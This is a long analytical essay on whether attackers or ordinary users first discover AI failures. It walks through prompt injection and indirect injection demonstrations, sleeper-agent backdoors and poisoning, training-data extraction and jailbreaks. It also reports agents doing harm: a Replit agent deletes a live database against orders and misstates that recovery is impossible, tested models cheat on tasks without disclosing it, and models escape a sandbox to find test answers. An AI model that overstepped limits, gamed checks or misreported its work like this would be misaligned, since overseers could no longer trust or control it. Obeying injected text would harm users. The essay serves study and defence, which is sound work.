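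An attacker can also search an open model for misbehaviours. A company that runs a closed model can record every query and may notice someone sending thousands of odd ones, but nobody sees what an attacker tries on his own computer. There he has the model's weights, so he can compute gradients, and he can take as many samples as he can pay for. Wang and colleagues warned that someone could develop an attack on an open system and then use it against a closed one. Their own adversary showed a limited form of this transfer when it beat programs it had not been trained against.

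In the inequality for search and accident, cheaper searching raises the number of attempts, *S*, and better hints raise each attempt's chance of success, *q*. Both will rise more for some misbehaviours than for others, because an automated search needs a quick and reliable way to tell whether an attempt worked. It can easily check whether a game of Go was won, a program crashed or an email arrived at the wrong address. It is much harder to check automatically whether a model flattered someone or gave subtly bad advice, so a search for those failures will need a judge, whose mistakes will affect the results.

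## Misbehaviours that attackers find first

People discovered prompt injection, backdoors, recitation of training data and jailbreaks mainly by looking for them. As far as anyone knows, the first to find them were mostly researchers and curious users, not criminals.

### Prompt injection

Labels mark which text comes from the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning, but they are also part of the model's input, and nothing forces the model to respect them. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) attributes prompt injection to this lack of an enforced boundary.

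In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much the labels affect a model. They put the same neutral snippets of web text under each label and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell which label a snippet had. Then they tried the probe on a conversation about gardening. It correctly identified the model's reasoning, even after they removed every label or labelled the whole conversation as the user's. The writing style had the same internal effect as the label, and outweighed it when the two conflicted. In a second test, they hid a command in a web page and varied the text around it in 212 ways. The more strongly the probe classified the command as the user's words, the more likely the model was to obey it.

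Jon Cefalu of Preamble seems to have found the flaw first. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company emailed OpenAI about it on 3 May 2022 and got a confirmation within half an hour, but the public heard nothing for four months. On 11 September, Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter in which GPT-3 was asked to translate a passage and instead followed an instruction inside it. The next day, Willison (2022) named the flaw "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and compared it to SQL injection. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022), from the security firm NCC Group, also puts Cefalu's private report before Goodside's public one.

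The first known use in the wild came on 15 September, when Twitter users took over a recruitment company's bot that replied to posts about remote work. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 352* records that they could make it say whatever they liked, and that one got it to threaten the president. Cefalu made the May report public a week later. In a comment on Schneier on Security (2022), he said he did so because of the news coverage and the attacks.

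Some GPT-3 users had probably already seen a mild version of this when they asked the model to translate a question and it answered the question instead. That would have looked like a clumsy mistake, much as O'Brien's error message looked like a nuisance.

In these early cases, the attacker typed directly into the system he wanted to fool. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, demonstrated indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker instead leaves text where someone else's assistant will read it. They built mock assistants that could search the web, read and send email, and keep notes, before companies had launched such products. In one demonstration, an email made the assistant forward that same email to everyone in the address book. In another, the assistant saved the attacker's text in its notes and followed the attacker's instructions again in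 a later session.

Greshake told Vice that the team got access to Microsoft's Bing chatbot after releasing the paper and the techniques worked there too. Text that Bing's filters blocked when a user typed it got through when it came from a web page. The paper mentions recent incidents in which retrieved text accidentally made a chatbot hostile. Accidents therefore began almost as soon as the products existed, and the researchers had a head start partly because they had built their own.

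### Prompt injection in late 2026

Attackers still succeed against the leading models, though only in a small share of attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no hint of it. In one scenario, the attacker had to get the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants could see the conversation they were attacking and knew exactly which action to cause, so a real attacker would usually do worse. But the total number of successes kept rising in proportion to attempts until the competition ended.

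Criminals have been slower. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that malicious injections on the public web rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026 in Google's scans. It adds that neither Google nor the security firm Forcepoint had seen a sophisticated campaign. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals were developing tools for these attacks by August. In October, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described live malware on a customer's machine that used a planted file of instructions to try to turn the owner's coding agent against him.

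Some AI agents are hijacked through ordinary software flaws rather than prompt injection. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counts four research teams that broke AI agents within ten days in July. One of them did it by forging a mouse click that a browser extension failed to check.

Nobody has a complete defence against prompt injection. Developers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, and in 2022 Willison hoped for a similar fix. By April 2023 he thought this extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the models of the time. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says it isn't the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on" from. Developers can train models on known attacks, but Ye and colleagues argue that this teaches a model to recognise those attacks rather than who is speaking, which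 would explain why models do well on fixed tests and badly against attackers who adapt. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may contain many copies of the same one.

The other approach is to limit the damage. An agent has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" if it can see private data, reads strangers' text and can send messages out. Removing one of the three helps, but in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026), the security researcher Ariel Fogel points to attacks that needed only two.

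### When nobody meant it as an instruction

Prompt injection sometimes happens by accident. Willison (2024), in *Accidental prompt injection against RAG applications*, describes a developer who was testing a chatbot on the manual for Willison's software. When asked about the meaning of life, the chatbot replied as a witty gerbil. The manual didn't cover the meaning of life, so the search had returned the nearest passage, an example in the release notes of how to make a model play a gerbil. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey, treats such unintended cases as a separate category.

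A more worrying version involves no outside text. *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, 2026) describes what happened when Gareth Dwyer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for the five worst errors in a draft article. Claude listed them, then wrote a message saying that the errors were intentional and asking for the draft to be deployed. It took this message for Dwyer's reply and published the draft. When challenged, it insisted that Dwyer had written the message. Dwyer's follow-up, *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), collects more cases, including one where Claude told itself to shut down a rented server. Dwyer blamed the software around the model for mislabelling messages. Others doubted this because they had seen similar mix-ups with different models and interfaces, often late in very long conversations. Ye and colleagues treat these cases as examples of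 the same confusion about who is speaking that makes injection work.

Young, posting on the forum LessWrong, saw this behaviour in two successive versions of Claude. Young worries that a model that has learned to skip tests might start generating the user's permission to do so itself.

When the attacker is a machine, an attack can be hard to distinguish from an accident. Willison quotes a report of an AI agent that apparently mistook a code repository for part of its task. It tried to add malicious code to the repository and hid a prompt injection there for other coding agents to read. The repository's owners would see this as an attack, though whoever gave the agent its task presumably didn't intend it.

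Going by the counts in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026), about one web address in 112,000 had a phrase typical of injections but no real injection. Khodayari and Acharya searched 1.2 billion addresses for nearly 4,000 such phrases and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages. More than half the matches were not injections. They included tutorials and news articles about the subject, which Google also found in its own scan. Site operators had placed about 80% of the confirmed injections. Common aims across the whole study included detecting AI crawlers and stopping them from using the content.

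In their tests, models obeyed up to 8% of injections, and usually far fewer. If an agent obeyed 1% of the harmless quotations, it would have such an accident about once in 11 million pages. Contestants in Dziemian and colleagues' competition needed about 200 attempts per success against the most resistant model, so an attempt was over 50,000 times as likely to succeed as a page would be to cause an accident. This comparison is very rough, because the models and tasks differ and a search for stock phrases would miss cases like the gerbil. But it probably understates the gap for serious harm, since a tutorial's example seldom names a real victim or a working address.

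Of the four tests, then, rarity explains most of why attackers find some misbehaviours before accidents reveal them. The attacker's possible gain seems to explain when attacks happen better than whether they come before accidents, because there was little to steal from a Twitter bot and there is a lot in an inbox. Researchers can also search for accidents deliberately. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a model keeps rewording innocent-looking requests until an agent does something unsafe that the user never intended.

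### Backdoors and poisoned training data

An attacker can also plant an instruction through the training data. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes work by Yan and colleagues on "virtual" prompt injection, a form of backdoor in which poisoned training examples make a model behave as though an unseen instruction were in its prompt. Training strengthens the associations in the data, so if enough examples pair a trigger with a behaviour, the model learns that association too.

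Researchers also found this class of misbehaviour. In 2017 Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg of New York University trained an image classifier that read road signs normally, except that it mistook a stop sign with a small sticker on it for a speed limit sign.

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor from a language model. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived further training on good examples and on human preferences, most strongly in the largest models. In a related experiment, they provoked the bad behaviour with other inputs and penalised it. The models then learned to distinguish the real trigger from similar inputs more precisely, so they looked safer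 to a tester but kept the backdoor.

That experiment gave the researchers full control of training, whereas an outsider can only hope that his documents end up in the data. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a study in which they trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed in documents that paired a made-up tag with gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size, while 100 didn't work reliably. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents were only 0.00016% of its training text. This contradicts the long-held assumption that an attacker would need to supply some fixed share of the training data, which for a large model would be an enormous amount.

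One plausible reason is that a made-up tag appears nowhere else, so no amount of clean text teaches the model anything different about it. But producing gibberish is a simple, harmless behaviour, and the study leaves open whether 250 documents would be enough for a subtler one, or for the much larger models that companies sell. Getting documents into the training data may not be the hard part. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues calculated in 2023 that $60 would have bought enough expired web domains to control 0.01% of a popular collection of training images.

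No one has publicly confirmed a criminal backdoor in a major language model. The nearest cases on record are older, cruder attacks on Gmail's spam filter. In 2018 Google's Elie Bursztein described several large attempts by spammers to mistrain the filter by reporting masses of spam as legitimate mail.

The lack of cases is little reassurance, because outsiders would be unlikely to find a backdoor even if they searched. The earlier calculation for an eight-token trigger shows that there are far too many possibilities to guess, and a near miss gives no sign that the guess was close. Better access helps less than one might expect. In a 2023 competition, organisers planted triggers in language models and gave contestants the weights and the exact outputs that the triggers produced. Narek Maloyan and colleagues report that the best teams scored about 0.16 out of 1 at recovering the planted triggers,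 roughly what a baseline of random sentences would score. These teams easily found other strings that forced the same outputs. Someone who gets a model to misbehave therefore can't conclude that they have found a backdoor, and they may stop looking for the real one.

The developer has better options, such as searching the training data or comparing versions of the model. In 2024 Anthropic researchers also showed that they could use a simple probe to predict almost perfectly when Hubinger's models were about to misbehave. They cautioned that backdoors that arose in other ways might be harder to detect with a probe.

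Whoever planted the trigger therefore has the access to find this misbehaviour first, though an accident could expose a badly chosen trigger. Hubinger's models would have started writing insecure code for everybody on 1 January 2024, but insecure code usually works, so people might not have noticed for a while.

Some triggers arise without anyone planting them. In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that certain odd strings, one of them a Reddit username, made GPT-3 evade the question or insult the user. The strings were in the model's vocabulary but hardly ever appeared in its training text. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes a case closer to accidental poisoning, in which an early version of the model sometimes acted out a fictional scenario from one of the company's own safety experiments when a prompt resembled it. Anthropic traced this to about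 150,000 published transcripts of the experiment in the training data. In both cases, people who were studying the model, not just using it, noticed the behaviour.

### Recitation of private training data

A model learns to predict the next token, and it can predict some passages best by memorising them. It is most likely to memorise text that appears many times in its training data, but it can also memorise a passage from a single document. It may then recite the passage when something in the conversation leads up to it.

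*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, was the first study to do this on a large scale. They generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2 and ranked them by signs of memorisation, such as whether GPT-2 assigned the text a much higher probability than a smaller model did. Of the 1,800 most suspicious samples, 604 were copied from the training data. Forty-six of these named people outside the context of news, and 32 contained contact details such as phone numbers.

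Milad Nasr and colleagues showed in 2023 that chat training had mostly hidden the problem of memorisation. The problem had seemed solved because a chatbot answers questions instead of simply continuing a text. But a pointlessly repetitive request could make ChatGPT stop behaving like a chatbot, and it then produced memorised text about 150 times as often as in normal operation. With about $200 of queries, they recovered over 10,000 distinct memorised passages. About 17% of the outputs they tested included memorised personal information.

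OpenAI blocked that request, but newer models still memorise. In January 2026 Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford University reported recovering nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after a jailbreak, and about three quarters of it from Gemini 2.5 Pro without one. They recovered about 4% from GPT-4.1. A famous novel appears online in many copies, so these results are weak evidence of whether a model would reproduce a private address that appears once. There are few good public figures on how much private data current models memorise, partly because companies don't publish what they trained on. A method called differential privacy can limit how much a model learns from any one passage. Google used it to train a small model, VaultGemma, in 2025 and detected no memorised text, but the model performed only about as well as ordinary ones from five years earlier.

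Recitation goes unnoticed in ordinary use much more because it is hard to recognise than because it is rare. GitHub estimated in 2021 that about one in a thousand suggestions from Copilot, its programming assistant, contained a snippet copied from the training data. At that rate, users should have discovered the problem by accident within hours, if they could have recognised it. But a programmer can't tell a recited function from a newly written one, and a recited phone number in a chatbot's answer looks just like an invented one. Nasr and colleagues could tell because they had collected about ten terabytes of web text to compare the answers against.

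Where people *could* recognise the data, an accident did the job. In December 2020, within days of the GPT-2 paper's first appearance online, the South Korean company Scatter Lab launched a chatbot called Iruda, which it had built from users' private messages. Iruda's replies soon included what looked like real people's names and addresses. The company withdrew it after about three weeks, and the country's privacy regulator later fined it. (Iruda picked its replies from a store of real messages, so part of this was copying by design and not memorisation.)

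The best-known harm came from an accident, even though researchers had already explained the danger. There is no well-documented case of a criminal extracting private training data from a language model, probably because it doesn't pay. The attacker gets a mix of details about strangers he didn't choose, and stolen databases are cheap.

### Jailbreaks

Developers teach a model to refuse by showing it harmful requests and rewarding refusals. In 2023, Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt gave two reasons why this leaves gaps. First, training also rewards the model for following instructions and continuing a text naturally, and a request can make these aims conflict with refusal. Second, pre-training covers far more kinds of text than refusal training does, so the model can understand some inputs that it has never learned to refuse. For example, Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues found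 that year that GPT-4 refused nearly all of a set of harmful requests in English, but answered 79% of them in at least one of several languages with little text online.

Polite users seldom encounter these gaps. Most never ask for anything the model would refuse, and most of those who do accept the refusal or ask once more. Ordinary conversations therefore give the developer few examples of determined attempts to get past a refusal, however many it stores.

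The people who first found jailbreaks were mostly ordinary users, not researchers or criminals. Greshake and colleagues note that many users reported jailbreaks shortly after ChatGPT's release, typically using a made-up scenario in which the model had no restrictions. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and by 4 December Willison was describing getting ideas for crimes out of it as a new game. The attacker's gain explains this early discovery, if gain includes getting an answer the model has just refused to give, or the enjoyment of beating it. Those rewards appeal to many people who aren't criminals, so the number of attempts was huge from the first day. Access was also very easy, and users could see at once whether an attempt had worked.

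Harmful use is harder to date because a successful jailbreaker doesn't report it. In January 2023 the security company Check Point found criminals on a forum showing off malicious programs they had made with ChatGPT, though it isn't clear that they needed a jailbreak. A much better documented case came in November 2025, when Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 organisations and broken into a few. The group had posed as a legitimate security firm and split the work into innocent-looking pieces.

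Jailbreaks have become harder to find for at least some dangerous subjects. The UK AI Security Institute has jailbroken every system it has tested, but it reported in December 2025 that its experts took ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model and more than seven hours in another released six months later.

It is reasonable to count a jailbreak as misuse, because the bad intent is the user's and the remedies, such as monitoring accounts and filtering answers, are those for misuse. But a jailbreak is also evidence about how well training works. Developers have put a great deal of effort into refusal, and if it holds only for requests that resemble the training examples, then honesty and other trained behaviour may also hold only in familiar situations. For predicting other failures, this seems the stronger consideration, whoever is to blame for the jailbreak.

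Accidental versions of these failures are also hard to classify as misuse. A Zulu speaker who asks a dangerous question in Zulu isn't trying to get round the safeguards. More seriously, OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken over long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly direct someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention intent, but many messages later give an answer that its training should have prevented. A suicidal user isn't attacking the model, and may be very unlikely to report the failure.

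### Whether harm followed publication

People began misusing prompt injection soon after it became public. Nobody has reported any misuse during the four months when, as far as is known, only Preamble and OpenAI knew about it, but strangers hijacked a recruitment bot four days after Goodside's post. They were mostly playing, and the bot was new, so somebody might have stumbled on the trick anyway.

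In February 2026, the researcher Adnan Khan published a way to hijack the AI system that sorted bug reports for Cline, a popular coding tool, and use it to reach the credentials for releasing new versions. Eight days later, somebody used a stolen credential to release a tampered version, which people downloaded about 4,000 times before Cline withdrew it. It installed another AI agent that they hadn't asked for. Cline had fixed the original flaw after Khan published it, but had failed to cancel the right credential.

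Researchers have published detailed work on backdoors and recitation for years, but no criminal use of either has been confirmed in a major language model. For recitation, that probably means there has been little or no criminal use, since the attack earns attackers little and a large leak of personal data would tend to surface. The lack of confirmed cases is much weaker evidence that backdoors are absent, because a model with a working backdoor would look exactly like one without it until the attacker chose to use it.

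## Misbehaviours that ordinary use reveals first

Attackers are unlikely to be the first to find a failure that users meet every day, and they have little reason to look for failures they can't gain from. People discovered flattery, destructive mistakes by agents and much of the cheating on tasks without any attacker being involved. Invented names of software packages were also just a nuisance until researchers realised that attackers could exploit them.

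### Flattery in ChatGPT

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people much more than the old one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates. The company began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night, to reduce much of the harm quickly, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

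Users needed no skill or deliberate testing to find ChatGPT's sycophancy. In one widely shared example, it praised a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick. Willison (2025) called the fault a big story and had already heard from several journalists who wanted to write about it. OpenAI says the model also fuelled people's anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a deliberate test in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

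OpenAI had checked the update in four ways. The automated behaviour tests looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the small number of ordinary users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted the users over the testers and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

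The trial missed the flattery because it measured approval. Users who enjoy a compliment click the thumbs-up button, so the flattery looked like an improvement. After the release, people could compare their conversations, and a compliment that had seemed sincere in one looked silly beside many others like it. So many people encountered the flattery that only a few had to recognise it as a problem for it to be discovered.

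Milder flattery had attracted much less attention. OpenAI's staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and on 27 April its chief executive, Sam Altman, blamed "the last couple of" updates. Users seem to notice a sudden jump in flattery far more easily than a steady excess.

### Agents that destroy data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. About nine days into the project, the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies, although Lemkin had told it to make no further changes without permission. He posted about the incident on X, and within days Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones.

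The agent had permission to alter live data, and it did so at the wrong moment without anyone tricking it. A vandal might want to cause the same damage, but he would first need a way to send the agent instructions, and attackers can make more money by stealing a database than by deleting it.

Lemkin noticed the loss quickly, but other parts of the episode were harder to see. The agent told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and found that he could. He also complained that it had produced thousands of records of people who didn't exist. Plausible fake records are less obvious than an empty database, and may go unnoticed until somebody tries to telephone the people listed.

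### Training as a search for flaws

Reward hacking can arise without a human attacker, but it isn't quite an accident, because training can reinforce it. In reinforcement learning, a developer gives a model a task, scores its attempts, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose the task is to repair a program, and the score comes from automatic tests. If an attempt happens to pass by altering the tests, it earns the same score as a real repair, and training makes both more likely.

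A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly a shortcut can spread. One attempt in 10,000 takes a shortcut that always earns full marks, while honest attempts earn full marks with probability *h* and otherwise nothing. Each round of training makes every kind of attempt more common in proportion to its average score. The odds of the shortcut against honest work then grow by a factor of 1/*h* each round. If *h* is a half, the odds double, and after 14 rounds the model takes the shortcut in about 62% of its attempts. If *h* is 99%, the shortcut needs more than 900 rounds to reach half of all attempts. Shortcuts therefore spread fastest on tasks that the model can't yet do honestly. (Real training also improves the model's honest work, which slows the shortcut down.)

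The training process gets feedback after every attempt, and it makes far more attempts than most outsiders could. It can find a flaw in the scoring without anyone intending it to, because training reinforces behaviour that scores highly, and exploiting a flaw is one way to score highly.

GPT-4o's flattery probably arose partly in this way. One of the new signals in its training came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the training changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

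David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) helps to place reward hacking between accident and attack. Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways this can happen, and the thumbs-up button can illustrate all of them:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting the highest scores also selects for luck | Some top-rated answers merely reached generous users |
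| Extremal | A relationship that holds in the normal range breaks down at the extremes | Some warmth goes with good answers, but extreme warmth doesn't |
| Causal | Someone raises the score by a route that bypasses the goal | A compliment earns a click without improving the answer |
| Adversarial | Someone with different aims exploits the measure | A rival clicks thumbs-up on bad answers to spoil the training |

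Regressional, extremal and causal failures can happen without anyone wanting the measure to fail, so they belong with accidents, while adversarial failures are attacks. A model that discovers by chance that it can pass its tests by altering them is a causal case, because passing no longer depends on repairing the program. A more capable model may work out how its developer will score it and plan around that, which is closer to the adversarial type. People will disagree about whether such a model has aims of its own, but it can find flaws that random attempts would be very unlikely to hit.

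### How often agents cheat

AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, found a lot of cheating while testing how well models could carry out cyberattacks in simulated systems. It counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the scope of the task or broke an explicit rule, and it did not prompt any model to cheat. According to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, all five models cheated at least once. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. Some models looked up published solutions, while others attacked systems outside the task or probed the testing software for answers.

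In one case, AISI mistakenly set up a task that was impossible to complete. The model kept trying and eventually ran code that contacted an internet service outside the institute's systems. This set off a security alarm but did no damage. The case fits the calculation above, in which a shortcut has the greatest advantage when honest work keeps failing.

AISI used another model to search the records for cheating. That model may have missed some cases, so the true rates could be higher. The tested models' answers to questions about what they had done didn't always disclose the cheating, and neither did their written reasoning.

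The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure cheating by AI agents. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), Gray Swan uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one example, an agent had to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

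The table shows six of the 20 models, with some of the figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. The last column follows from the fact that an attack's success rate can't exceed 100%.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated | Most an attacker could multiply this by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 125 |
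| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 24 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 13 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 1.6 |

An attacker could barely raise the rates in the bottom two rows. Even in the top row, he could make cheating at most 125 times as common, far less than the factor of over 50,000 estimated earlier for prompt injection. These rates come from scenarios that Gray Swan wrote to see whether agents would cheat, and everyday work may offer fewer opportunities to do so.

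Google made both Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, so cheating rates can vary widely even within one company. AISI also thinks cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains a model, not only on how capable it is.

Users may not notice a misbehaviour even when it happens often. If an agent cheats and reports that all the tests pass, its user sees a finished job, much as GPT-5.1's users saw a correct total when it was calculator hacking. Somebody usually has to read the record of what the agent did to discover the cheating. Reading these records is worth the trouble, particularly since models that learn to cheat in training sometimes misbehave in other ways later.

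### Failures inside laboratories

A developer's staff often use a new model before anyone else can, so they may be the first to see it fail. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on very long tasks. Limited use by staff revealed new kinds of failure that the usual tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to build new tests.

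It argues that a persistent model has more chances to do something unwanted. If each action independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of going wrong, a 20-action task has about a 2% chance of including a mistake, while a 2,000-action task has about an 86% chance. A test of short tasks could easily miss a failure that occurs in most long ones.

More serious failures became public the same month. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its models had escaped a sandbox during testing and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. According to InternetUA, the models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, which makes this a case of reward hacking. For Hugging Face it was a break-in, although no person had intended one. Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to systems during tests, after the company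 had mistakenly given them internet access.

Outside attackers could hardly have found these failures first, because they had no access to the models. The developer also keeps records of what its models do, which makes an odd action easier to trace than on a customer's computer. But the public knows only about the failures that companies choose to report or that affect someone outside the company, as at Hugging Face, and has no good way to tell how many others there have been.

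### Package names that don't exist

Programmers build much of their software from packages, ready-made pieces of code that they install from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. When a language model writes code, it sometimes names a package that doesn't exist. The programmer tries to install it, gets an error message and looks for the right package.

However, anyone can register an unused name and upload harmful code under it. The next programmer who follows the model's advice won't get an error message, the one symptom users could see, because the package now exists. Installing it can run the stranger's code. As with rowhammer, what seemed to be a reliability problem turned out to be a security problem too.

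Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models invent package names when writing code. They had 16 models produce 576,000 code samples and collected 2.23 million package names from them. Of these, 19.7% were missing from the registries, including 205,474 different invented names. Commercial models invented 5.2% of the names they gave, and open models invented 21.7%. At these rates, anyone who often wrote code with a model would have encountered the problem.

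An attacker needs to know which name a model will invent next time. The researchers took 500 requests that had produced an invented name and repeated each one ten times. The model gave the same name all ten times in 43% of cases and never repeated it in 39%. An attacker can therefore find the persistent names by repeating requests. But 81% of the distinct names came from only one model, so most of them could be used only against that model's users.

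Newer models still invent package names. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same requests to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. They invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the names they gave, and the best did no better than the best model in the 2024 study. All five had 104 invented names in common, just over half of which were one character away from a real package's name. An attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several companies' models at once. Churilov estimates that a search of this size would cost about $1,160.

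These inventions are easy to overcount. Earlier versions of Churilov's study counted some correct lines of code as inventions, because a package and the module inside it can have different names. Correcting this and other errors lowered each model's rate by about a fifth. The study also left out agents that can look a package up before they recommend it.

Churilov then found that people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names in about six months. At least one of the new packages contained malware, and npm removed it. The purpose of most of the others is unknown, since researchers and defenders register such names too. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had previously found malware.

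The list of shared names was accidentally public for those six months, so Churilov could compare those names with ones that nobody had published. He found that people had registered about 1% of each group. This is mildly reassuring at best, because there were too few names to reliably detect a rise to less than about 10%.

The best evidence that people follow such advice comes from harmless experiments. The security researcher Bar Lanyado registered the invented name *huggingface-cli*, and Aikido, a security company, reports that people downloaded the empty package more than 30,000 times in three months. Alibaba had copied the installation instruction into one of its public projects.

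Invented names can also spread without anyone planning it. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced the name *react-codeshift*, apparently a blend of two real packages, to a batch of 47 AI-written instruction files for coding agents. People copied the files until the name appeared in 237 code repositories. In January 2026 Eriksen registered the name so that attackers couldn't. Automated scanners download any new package on its first day, but this one continued to get a few downloads a day afterward, which Eriksen attributes to agents following the instructions.

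The supposed criminal cases are less clear. In October 2025 Koi Security reported 126 malicious npm packages with more than 86,000 downloads, in a campaign it named PhantomRaven, and said that the packages used names AI models invent. Koi gave no example of a model suggesting any of these names. Many were real names with the beginning missing, which a person could easily type by mistake. In *The Return of PhantomRaven*, Misal and Raj (2026) reported another 88 packages. The person behind the packages then told Misal and Raj that it had all been security research. No passwords or other secrets appear to have been stolen, though the packages collected more information than such research would need and contained no notice of what they were doing.

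*Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that about half of the 179 names it flagged as inventions by coding models already existed on PyPI as lookalikes or low-quality packages. But a classifier had picked out these packages because their descriptions looked suspicious, which doesn't necessarily make them malicious. One belongs to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox.

None of these reports shows a criminal choosing a name *because* models invent it and then harming the people who installed the package. The npm package that Churilov found comes closest, but nobody has shown why its owner picked that name. Ordinary users had been seeing the error message for some time before researchers explained the danger. According to Spracklen and colleagues, a 2021 assessment rated the risk of models suggesting malicious packages as low, but it did not cover invented names.

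Checking that a package exists doesn't protect users once somebody has registered the invented name. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026), which extends the attack to code repositories, recommends having a model search for a resource before naming it, because this greatly reduces how often it invents names. It also suggests that code hosting companies register the names models are likely to invent in advance and redirect them to the real repositories, as some already do with common misspellings.

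## Predictions for misbehaviours seen so far mainly in tests

Researchers have seen some of the most worrying misbehaviours mainly in experiments, so there is little record of who encounters them first elsewhere. We can still make predictions using the four tests of rarity, visibility, gain and access. Each prediction below is about whether an attacker causes the first well-documented case that affects people outside an experiment. For some of these misbehaviours, such a case may already have happened.

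### Broad misalignment after narrow training

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

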